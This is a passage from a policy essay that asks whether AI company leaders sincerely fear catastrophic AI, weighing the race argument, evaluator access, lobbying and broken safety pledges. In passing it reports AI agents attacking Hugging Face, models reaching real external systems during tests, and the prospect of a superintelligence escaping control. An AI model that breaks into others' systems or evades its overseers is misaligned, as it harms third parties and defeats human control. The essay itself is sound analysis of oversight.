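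That tournament ended before ChatGPT's release, and the superforecasters have since become much more impressed by AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from spring 2026 that asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. The superforecasters might still think extinction very unlikely, since a forecaster can expect capable AI without expecting it to kill anyone, but the 0.38% estimate is too old to cite as their current view.

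*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. They could favour this because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks, so the result doesn't show how many fear extinction.

### Worried people choose these jobs

The employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) had 1,171 signatories and warned of a "real risk" that AI would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories included Pachocki and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left for another company. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.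 One possible explanation for these warnings is that people who work with the newest models see something in them that frightens them.

Anthropic's senior employees may have been frightened before they joined. The company's founders left OpenAI largely because of disagreements about safety, and it has attracted people with similar worries ever since. That could explain why Marks finds the most senior employees the most concerned, even if none of them has seen anything alarming.

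Self-selection can have a very large effect. Before hearing any speaker, the audience at the Harvard event answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, and its median estimate was about ten times the survey's. The organisers had added a word to the question, and the event took place more than two years after the survey, but the main reason for the difference was probably that people worried about AI were more likely to attend.

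There are also plenty of worried researchers to hire. If 38% of the 20,000 people AI Impacts contacted put the chance of something like extinction at 10% or more, that is 7,600 people, over six times the number who signed the July petition. The companies could have hired all their researchers from people who were already worried, without showing any of them a frightening result.

This is a good objection to treating employees' fear as evidence of danger, but it supports their sincerity, because people who chose their jobs on account of the danger presumably believe in it. A better test of whether the work itself frightens people would be to follow employees who joined without much concern and see how many changed their minds. Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, and he abandoned that view while he was at Google. But he is only one person,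 and the chatbots that impressed him were mostly ones the public could use too.

Selection also filters very worried people out of the companies. Someone who is certain that superintelligence will kill everyone is unlikely to apply, and people like Kokotajlo and Coxon leave. Whatever the true risk is, those who stay will tend to be worried enough to sign statements but not enough to quit.

### Whether early belief lasts

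Leaders who were sincere in 2013 or 2015 may not be sincere in 2026. A chief executive can stop believing something and keep saying it, because employees joined the company for that belief and would leave if he dropped it. Amodei would face this problem more than anyone. If he decided that AI was safe and said so, he would lose the trust of many of his best researchers.

Such a change would be hard to hide for long, however. Amodei works every day with people who discuss the danger in detail and who, like Hubinger, criticise their employer's plans in public. They would probably notice if he no longer cared about the answer, and some would resign and say so. His worry can also be traced continuously from the 2013 meeting, through the safety team and the arguments at OpenAI, to his recent essays, with no obvious point at which he could have stopped believing and started pretending.

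Altman's forecast became more optimistic when OpenAI needed it to, and colleagues who knew him well doubted both his honesty and his motives. He probably did fear superintelligence in 2015, since he wrote about it at length before he had OpenAI to promote. In 2026 he may fear it again, or may never have stopped. His public statements can't settle what he believes, because over the past decade he has talked both like someone who fears the technology and like someone selling it.

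## Whether believing it can justify building it

Amodei runs a company that builds the technology he fears. Many critics take this as proof that he and other AI company leaders can't mean what they say. In *The Big Whine*, Baker (2026) thinks people with such a fear would simply shut their companies down. He compares them to a fertilizer company that discovers its product is a carcinogen that could kill millions, warns the public, and keeps making it. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes the same objection in its title.

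The comparison leaves out the other fertilizer companies. If they sold the same carcinogen and would take over the first company's customers, closing the first company would save few lives. If its version was less deadly than theirs, staying open might even save some. But nobody would accept that excuse without checking that its version was less deadly, or asking why the government didn't ban every version.

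### The race argument

The leaders' main defence is the race argument, that a careful developer should build dangerous AI because less careful ones will build it anyway. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, calls Anthropic's work on AI "a calculated bet" of this kind. The full argument has four premises:

1. Others will build powerful AI whatever one company does. Amodei wrote in his January essay that they would do so "nearly as fast".
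2. Catastrophe is less likely if a careful developer is at the front.
3. A company at the front can influence the rules and its rivals' behaviour.
4. The benefits of AI are large enough to justify some risk.

Someone who accepts these premises can consistently fear extinction and keep building. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show how little the fear might restrain them. Each developer chooses between deploying AI now and waiting. A catastrophe would hurt all of them equally, whoever caused it, so it cancels out when they compare the two options, and its severity doesn't affect how hard they race. This result depends on the risk being the same whoever deploys first, which Anthropic denies, but the model does show that a developer can believe in the danger and still race.

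So Baker can't infer bad faith from the companies' decision to keep building. By the same reasoning, the leaders' sincerity shouldn't reassure the public much.

### When joining the race helps

A simple example illustrates what the argument depends on. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads the race and 10% if a careful one does. If a careful company joins a field of careless ones, with a 40% chance of taking the lead, and nothing else changes, the risk falls from 20% to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%.

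But a new competitor also makes everyone hurry, which raises both risks. Entry helps only if the increase is below 4 percentage points.

| | Risk if the careful company leads | Risk if a careless company leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | | 20% | 20% |
| Entry, competition adds 3 points | 13% | 23% | 19% |
| Entry, competition adds 5 points | 15% | 25% | 21% |

More generally, if the entrant's chance of leading is *p*, the risk under a careless leader is *r*, and the risk under a careful leader is *c*, entry helps when competition adds less risk than *p*(*r* − *c*). The numbers used here are only illustrations. Nobody knows the real ones or could measure the difference between three points and five, which determines whether the careful company's entry raises or lowers the risk.

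### Three companies founded on the same argument

The founders of three companies have each used some version of the race argument. Altman used it in his 2015 email to Musk about building advanced AI before Google, and they started OpenAI that year. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, largely over safety, and founded Anthropic. When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said the choice was between being a spectator and being a participant, according to Hagy (2023).

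Each founder may have had good reasons to distrust the existing companies. But those companies kept competing when a supposedly safer one entered, so Google now has three more competitors than it would if none of the founders had acted on the argument.

Developers also can't all be the most careful. Suppose an entrant has a 40% chance of leading and thinks the risk would be 10% if it led, but the true figure is 18%. The risk is 20% if another developer leads, and competition adds three points in either case. The entrant sincerely expects to lower the total risk from 20% to 19%, but it actually raises the risk to 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 23% = 22.2%.

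Distrust between companies can make each one less careful, too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a model of this that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. In the model, each team decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. A number from zero to one represents how much a team would hate to see a rival win. At zero, the team is equally happy whoever wins, so it has no reason to cut safety. At one, a rival's victory is as bad for it as a disaster, so it will take large risks to win.

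A company founded because its rivals seemed dangerous is likely to have a high estimate of the danger. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

### Testing the premises

The argument that others would build AI anyway was easier to make when Anthropic was a small newcomer. Karpf points out that Anthropic is now winning the race. The most advanced AI would arrive at about the same time if a company in last place quit, but it would arrive later if the leader slowed down, at least until another company overtook it, and the companies behind would have less reason to hurry. Amodei acknowledges the problem in his November essay, writing that a company has more influence on its rivals when it leads, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In the model, then, a better chance of leading comes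 with more points of added risk.

Acting on the premise can also make it true. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that one side's racing makes the other side more likely to race. If so, a company can't treat its rivals' plans as fixed when deciding what to do. The paper gives this as one reason to reject the common view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between countries would also leave less time for alignment, divert resources from safety research, and make cooperation and public debate harder.

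The second premise assumes that a careful company stays careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested something similar by having people choose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster, but each use added to the risk. The researchers varied the maximum risk across three versions of the game to see whether people responded to the danger, their own taste for risk, or their position in the race. The researchers found that falling behind drove people to develop unsafely. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment is a rough guide to companies that may endanger everyone. Still, the 10% in the model may apply only while the careful company is comfortably ahead.

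Coxon similarly said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

Amodei has the most to say about the third premise, influence. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If the careful company's example cut the risk under a careless leader by five points, entry would help as long as competition added less than seven points, instead of four, because the company would do some good even if it lost. But the evidence for this effect is mostly Amodei's own account, and companies can copy one another's bad practices as well as their good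 ones.

If the first premise is true, others will build AI anyway, and the cures will arrive with or without Anthropic. The fourth premise, about benefits, therefore doesn't support joining the race. The benefits are a reason not to stop everybody, and Amodei uses them this way when he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Someone who was building AI only because others will would welcome a ban that covered everyone, so this isn't Amodei's only reason.

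Even very large benefits don't justify much haste. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI could end all death on the day it arrived, a two-year delay would mean about 120 million more deaths, or 1.5% of the world's 8 billion people. Counting only people alive now, the delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two, used well, could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. If he is right, and the risk is anywhere near Hubinger's 10%, anyone who wants the benefits has reason to take the extra time.

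### Stopping, and the problem of China

Soares, who discussed his and Yudkowsky's book on the podcast Clearer Thinking, rejects the second premise. Like Amodei, he thinks companies grow AI systems more than they build them, but he concludes that nobody can choose what goals the systems end up with. He argues that a superintelligence could kill people without hating them, as builders kill the ants on a construction site. Soares therefore thinks it hardly matters which company develops one first, and wants governments to stop all of them.

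In the model, whether entry helps depends heavily on this disagreement. If the risk is 99% with a careless leader and 95% with a careful one, entry helps only if competition adds less than 1.6 percentage points to the risk. A careful company could then barely speed up its competitors without raising the overall risk.

The model also leaves out the possibility that governments stop the race with a ban. Suppose a ban would remove the risk and has a 20% chance of happening if the careful company stays out. The total risk without entry is then 16%. If one more wealthy company with a reputation for safety makes a ban seem less necessary, the chance of one might fall to 10%. If competition adds three points of risk, the total with entry is 0.9 × 19% = 17.1%, so entry now raises the risk rather than lowering it. However, a company at the front might instead make an agreement more likely, as Amodei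 is trying to do.

The leaders usually answer proposals to stop by saying that authoritarian states wouldn't. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed down was "absolutely correct". In the September essay, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He says that if those projects got ahead, they would take alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoided a disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily.

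Bauschard accuses Amodei of assuming that AI that might escape American control would obey Beijing. This is unfair, because the passage he quotes considers both possibilities. He makes a better point when he asks what counts as a lead. China could have the best model for a month without gaining any military advantage, because drones also require factories, minerals and trained people. This matters because Amodei thinks how far companies can slow down depends on the size of the lead. Bauschard also warns that China might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI if it thought the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage.

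"Carefully preventing" also overstates how careful the American companies were. By then, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Hubinger had admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If an American superintelligence escaped control, it wouldn't matter much that a Chinese one might have escaped too.

A large American lead is a reason to think that the United States could slow down without being overtaken. Anthropic itself says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of frontier AI. *America First* describes the United States as the only country able to produce a frontier model and asks whether it could slow down alone. Amodei's plan is to deny China advanced chips and "spend" the time this gains on building AI more carefully. This plan is a coherent answer to Soares for anyone who thinks careful development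 can work.

Fear of China can't justify a race among Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because they are all subject to American law. Amodei agrees that rules could manage this part of the race. The companies' leaders may say that those rules don't exist yet, but then their argument for building depends on how hard they push for them.

### Motivated reasoning

The leaders might accept the race argument partly because it suits them. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that would seem reasonable to an impartial observer. But their motives affect which justifications they look for and how carefully they check them. In one of her earlier experiments, students read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of it were less convinced than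 women who drank little, while men's consumption made no such difference.

The race argument is very easy to distort in this way because its conclusion depends on several guesses, and a small change in one of them can reverse it. An executive who wants to keep building could justify it by guessing that competition adds three percentage points of risk when an impartial person would have guessed five, without denying the danger or inventing any facts.

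Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the case that money is their motive. They could still be attached to their work, their colleagues and the idea that they are the responsible ones. Fear of China is also useful to the industry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, told Trump that America must win "the AI War".

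If motivated reasoning explains why the race argument is popular, people with no stake in it should find it less convincing. Coxon roughly fits this prediction. CTech reports that he concluded no company could currently be trusted to develop AI that outperforms humans at a broad range of tasks, although he still owns shares in OpenAI, which if anything give him a financial interest in building it. Hinton and Bengio signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Their signatures don't show that they reject the race argument altogether, because they might still prefer a careful company to lead until there is a ban.

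Some outsiders accept the argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of AI safety work, to join Anthropic, and published his reasons. But self-selection also makes outsiders' views harder to interpret. People who find the argument convincing tend to join the companies and acquire a stake in them, so the remaining outsiders will be disproportionately unconvinced even if the argument is good.

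Asking what would make the leaders stop is more revealing. The race argument relies on facts that could change, so people who believe it for the stated reasons should be able to say which changes would make it fail. For example, a company might promise to stop if outside evaluators found it no safer than its rivals, or if it was well ahead and nobody was close enough to take its place. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic decides that safe AI is impossible, which is a much vaguer condition.

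Anthropic had a more specific rule but weakened it in February 2026. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reports that the company had previously paused development of potentially dangerous models, but would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. This makes sense under the race argument, because a pause achieves less when another company already offers a similar model. But if two companies follow the same rule, each one's release can excuse the other from pausing, so neither may ever have to pause.

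The leaders are more specific about what would let them slow down. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggested in June that a slowdown might help if its peers around the world agreed and somebody could enforce it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. Someone who sincerely believed the race argument would ask for this, but so would someone who wanted to keep building and expected nobody to agree.

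### The atomic scientists

Many physicists joined the atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Leo Szilard had helped to draft the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist from Warsaw, found the idea of using his knowledge to make such a weapon "abhorrent" (quoted in Nuclear Museum, *Manhattan Project Spotlight*), but he joined anyway. "I convinced myself", he later wrote, that the only way to stop Germany from using a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate (quoted in Miller, 2005, *Leaving the Manhatten Project*).

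Rotblat's reason applied only while Germany might get a bomb. He came to Los Alamos in early 1944 and soon doubted that his presence was justified, but he stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. In the interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he resigned as soon as he learned, in late 1944, that Germany had abandoned its project long before. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds.

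Szilard stayed and objected from inside. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition to President Truman. They wrote that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on America, and asked him not to bomb Japan unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Truman apparently never saw the petition, and neither leaving the project nor objecting from inside prevented the bombing of Hiroshima. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, applies the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for these two choices, "exit" and "voice", to people who work at AI companies.

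The race argument was stronger for the atomic scientists than it is for AI developers. They had calculated that their bomb wouldn't set the atmosphere on fire, and an American bomb could deter a German one. If a careful company loses control of its superintelligence, having built it first won't deter anybody. AI developers therefore have to show both that a rival's product would be worse and that their own is safe enough to build.

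AI developers also have no clear point at which to stop. Rotblat could leave the bomb project when he learned that the German one was over, but AI developers have named Google, OpenAI and China as the rival at different times, and there will probably always be another. Germany was not the bomb project's only rival either. Rotblat recalled hearing the project's director, General Leslie Groves, say in 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally.

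Most of the scientists stayed after Germany was out of the race. In his 1985 article, Rotblat wrote that many were curious to see whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Richard Feynman, who had also joined because of Germany, told the BBC in 1981 that he had acted immorally by forgetting that reason, and that it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated.

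## Whether the companies act as the warnings imply

Rotblat left the bomb project when his reason for joining no longer applied. The AI executives are staying, but their companies still decide what to release, what to promise and which laws to oppose. Some of these decisions cost the companies money, so they are stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay.

### When an act shows belief

A costly signal is an act that shows a person holds a belief, because someone without that belief would not find the act worthwhile. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. In his model, employers can infer from a degree that a person is able, even if the course taught them nothing, as long as less able people find a degree too hard to be worth getting.

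A high price isn't enough. Suppose that a safety measure costs a company *C* and brings it *B* in goodwill, publicity and easier hiring. A company that really fears AI also gains *S*, the value it puts on making a catastrophe less likely. A company that is only pretending will take the measure if *B* is greater than *C*, while a frightened one will take it if *B* + *S* is greater than *C*. The measure therefore tells them apart only when

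*B* < *C* < *B* + *S*.

If delaying a model costs $2 billion and earns $1 billion in goodwill, a company that fears extinction and values the added safety at $3 billion will delay, but one that only pretends to fear it won't. If the goodwill is worth $2.5 billion, both will delay, and outsiders can't tell them apart. If the goodwill is worth $1 billion but the frightened company values the added safety at only $500 million, perhaps because its rivals will release similar models anyway, neither will delay. Failing to make an expensive sacrifice is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than critics often assume, and weaker than failing to make a cheap one.

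Sacrifices by the companies mainly help test whether self-interest explains their warnings. They don't help much in distinguishing sober risk assessment from an apocalyptic movement, because people in either group would make sacrifices, and the comparison with older prophecies doesn't predict what companies will do.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei promised to let in outside evaluators, who would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

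By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. The company can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, according to Sizov's Ukrainian article *Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the hood* (2026).

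METR published its first results under the new access on 5 November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had worked on them for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models.

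That finding did Anthropic little harm, since it supports Amodei's own argument for slowing down and may even please investors. Other findings were less welcome. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version was more tentative. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under double, and it considered a figure above double plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had only wanted to look careful, it would not have let anyone compare the two versions.

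The access has serious limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. The evaluators were free to disclose that this had happened, but readers have to trust their interpretation of the redacted evidence. They also say that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the narrow categories it described in October. METR's team started on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay, so his commitment partly extended something the company was already doing.

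### Can the evaluators stay independent?

Karpf, who thinks that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, expects the industry to capture the evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and the government can impose large fines. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the engineer at the next desk will eventually apply for the engineer's job. Karpf instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

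Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it provides meaningful oversight.

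So far METR hasn't behaved as though Anthropic had captured it. It took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. By August, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. In May, METR (2026) published a review concluding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticising the sample size and wording of a staff survey that the report relied on. This is some evidence of independence, but the closer arrangement is only a few months old, and the career incentives Karpf describes would take longer to have an effect.

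The best reply to Karpf is that one firm can make only unilateral commitments. Anthropic can't give METR legal powers or force Google to admit evaluators, and Amodei asked governments to require the same commitment from other companies. His remaining steps, common limits on AI progress and coordination with China, need other people's agreement.

This reply is right about the law but slightly too generous to Anthropic, because a company can bind itself by contract. Anthropic could guarantee access for five years, let an independent arbitrator decide what to redact, or give evaluators the power to delay a release. It would give up far more under those terms than under the ones it announced in October, and they would be much better evidence that it meant what it said.

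Amodei went somewhat further in November. He proposed five principles for legislation, under which companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, let evaluators in, keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slow down progress at the frontier. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. The company can abandon these steps with little consequence until it formalises them, which he said it hoped to do over time.

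### Models held back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and soon became the best-known AI company, while Anthropic didn't release Claude until March 2023. Few people outside Anthropic knew about the decision to wait, so it earned the company little goodwill at the time. The delay is probably the best evidence in any of the companies' records that a developer would give up commercial advantage for safety, though the sacrifice looks larger in hindsight because even OpenAI didn't expect ChatGPT to be so popular.

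Google also held back its chatbots before ChatGPT appeared, but its managers told staff that mistakes could damage the company's reputation, which is enough to explain the decision without a fear of extinction. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for nine months because it worried about misuse, but it had no products to sell then and the delay got a lot of press.

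In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. This lost the company sales but also advertised the model's power. Criminals could have used such a model immediately, so a company with no fear of superintelligence might have made the same choice.

It is hard to tell how much some more recent delays set the companies back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security, and that an OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither spokesperson is reported to have given the length of any delay, and a company that might lose the lead by waiting a year would give up little by waiting a week.

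On 9 October, Anthropic announced that it was cutting all its internal evaluations off from the live internet until it could reliably catch models that misbehaved there. *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the company did so after finding more cases of its models reaching real systems during tests. Any company would want to stop its products from breaking into other people's computers, even if its only reason was to avoid lawsuits.

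### Laws they supported and laws they fought

The companies' lobbying is more revealing than their general calls for regulation, because a specific bill would impose obligations on them. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes and let the state sue them if they didn't.

OpenAI and Google opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI said the federal government should regulate the risks it covered, which is a reasonable view, but Congress was not close to passing a comparable law. Anthropic first asked legislators to weaken the bill, partly by limiting the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they amended it, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not quite endorse it. Musk supported the bill, although it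 would have covered his own company, xAI.

Altman has changed his position on binding rules much as he changed his tone about extinction. In May 2023, he asked the US Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful models. Time reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has since proposed industry-wide limits. Altman called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while, but the limits don't exist yet, so his praise doesn't commit OpenAI to anything.

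Anthropic's support for regulation has grown. It backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. In June 2026, Amodei went further, asking for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks. He compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

In his November essay, Amodei also answers part of the accusation that Anthropic wants regulatory capture. Sacks had accused the companies of seeking an approval process that would override product liability law. Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that states should be free to go beyond federal rules in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and strongly agrees with them. A company seeking a legal shield would be unlikely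 to ask to remain liable and to face state rules on top of federal ones.

OpenAI's president and Anthropic have also funded opposite sides of the debate over state regulation of AI. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped to fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes such regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports it. The gift was large by political standards but very small for Anthropic, which could earn it back if the resulting laws suited the company. Anthropic's support for a law that would allow its own releases to be blocked is better evidence of sincerity, though the company loses nothing by it unless Congress acts.

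### Promises that gave way

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard required for that model to exclude some attempts by insiders to steal the model. In February 2026, it exempted itself from pausing in cases where a competitor had a comparable model.

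The race argument is a defence of the February change, but Anthropic already knew about its competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Keeping the promise required little sacrifice then, and Anthropic qualified it as the models approached the point where keeping it might require a lot. An insincere company would have done this and a sincere one might have, so the change is modest evidence of self-interest.

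OpenAI similarly said in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind says in its safety framework that its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

OpenAI made a far more dramatic promise in its 2018 charter. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. Under the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic, even though Altman endorsed Amodei's plan for a slowdown. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, so it can always say that the conditions haven't been met. It has never had to give anything up to keep the promise,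 and may never have to.

A broken promise about computing power is more damaging. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to learning to control superintelligence, over four years. People familiar with the team responsible told Fortune in May 2024 that it never received anything close to that amount. By then its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. The computing power would have gone directly to the problem that Altman said could mean "lights out for all of us". OpenAI could have kept the promise without its rivals' cooperation, although the same chips could also have helped it stay ahead of them.

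Google has broken smaller promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, it and other developers promised to be open about how they test for severe risks. Google then made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document about the model about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused it of breaking its word, while Google said that it had kept its commitments. In February 2025, Google had also dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons. DeepMind's founders had made such a promise a condition of selling Google their company. Neither decision shows much about whether Hassabis fears extinction, but both suggest that competition makes Google less likely to keep its promises.

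At least at one time, Google DeepMind did not use fear to sell AI. Vishal Maini, a former employee, said in an interview quoted by Herbst that when he joined, nobody at any level could talk publicly about human extinction. Herbst notes that marketing departments don't usually ban their most effective message. The rule also means that Google's public silence was not good evidence that its staff felt safe.

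The gap between words and conduct is widest at xAI. Musk has warned about AI for longer than most executives, yet xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework and published one that August. In July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a report on safety testing. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called this "reckless". He works for a competitor, but anyone could see that the report was missing. A safety report costs almost nothing compared with training a model, so even a slight fear of catastrophe should justify writing one.

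### Growth and the stock market

In a September essay, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace. This is less hypocritical than it sounds, because METR finished its work less than seven weeks after the essay and measured progress over about a year, so it couldn't tell whether Anthropic had slowed down since. Also, Amodei's only unilateral promise concerned the evaluators, and he wanted the companies to slow down together. Still, Anthropic had been responsible for a good deal of the speed he wanted to reduce.

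Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest initial public offering ever, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. SpaceX, which had merged with xAI in February, set the previous record of $75 billion in June.

Karpf counted Anthropic's planned stock market listing against Amodei. But a developer who believes the race argument needs money to stay ahead, so a company would list whether it was motivated by fear or greed. Judged by Karpf's test, Altman would rank above Amodei because he postponed OpenAI's listing, even though Karpf trusts Altman less.

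The listing may make Anthropic's later behaviour easier to interpret. Shareholders will probably lose money if the company holds back an important model. This will make it harder for a chief executive to order a delay, but any delay will be more convincing evidence that the company believes its warnings.

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. In February 2026, for example, it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using its products. The refusal shows that Anthropic will lose business over a principle, but the principle wasn't about extinction. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

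### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". AP reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

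The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

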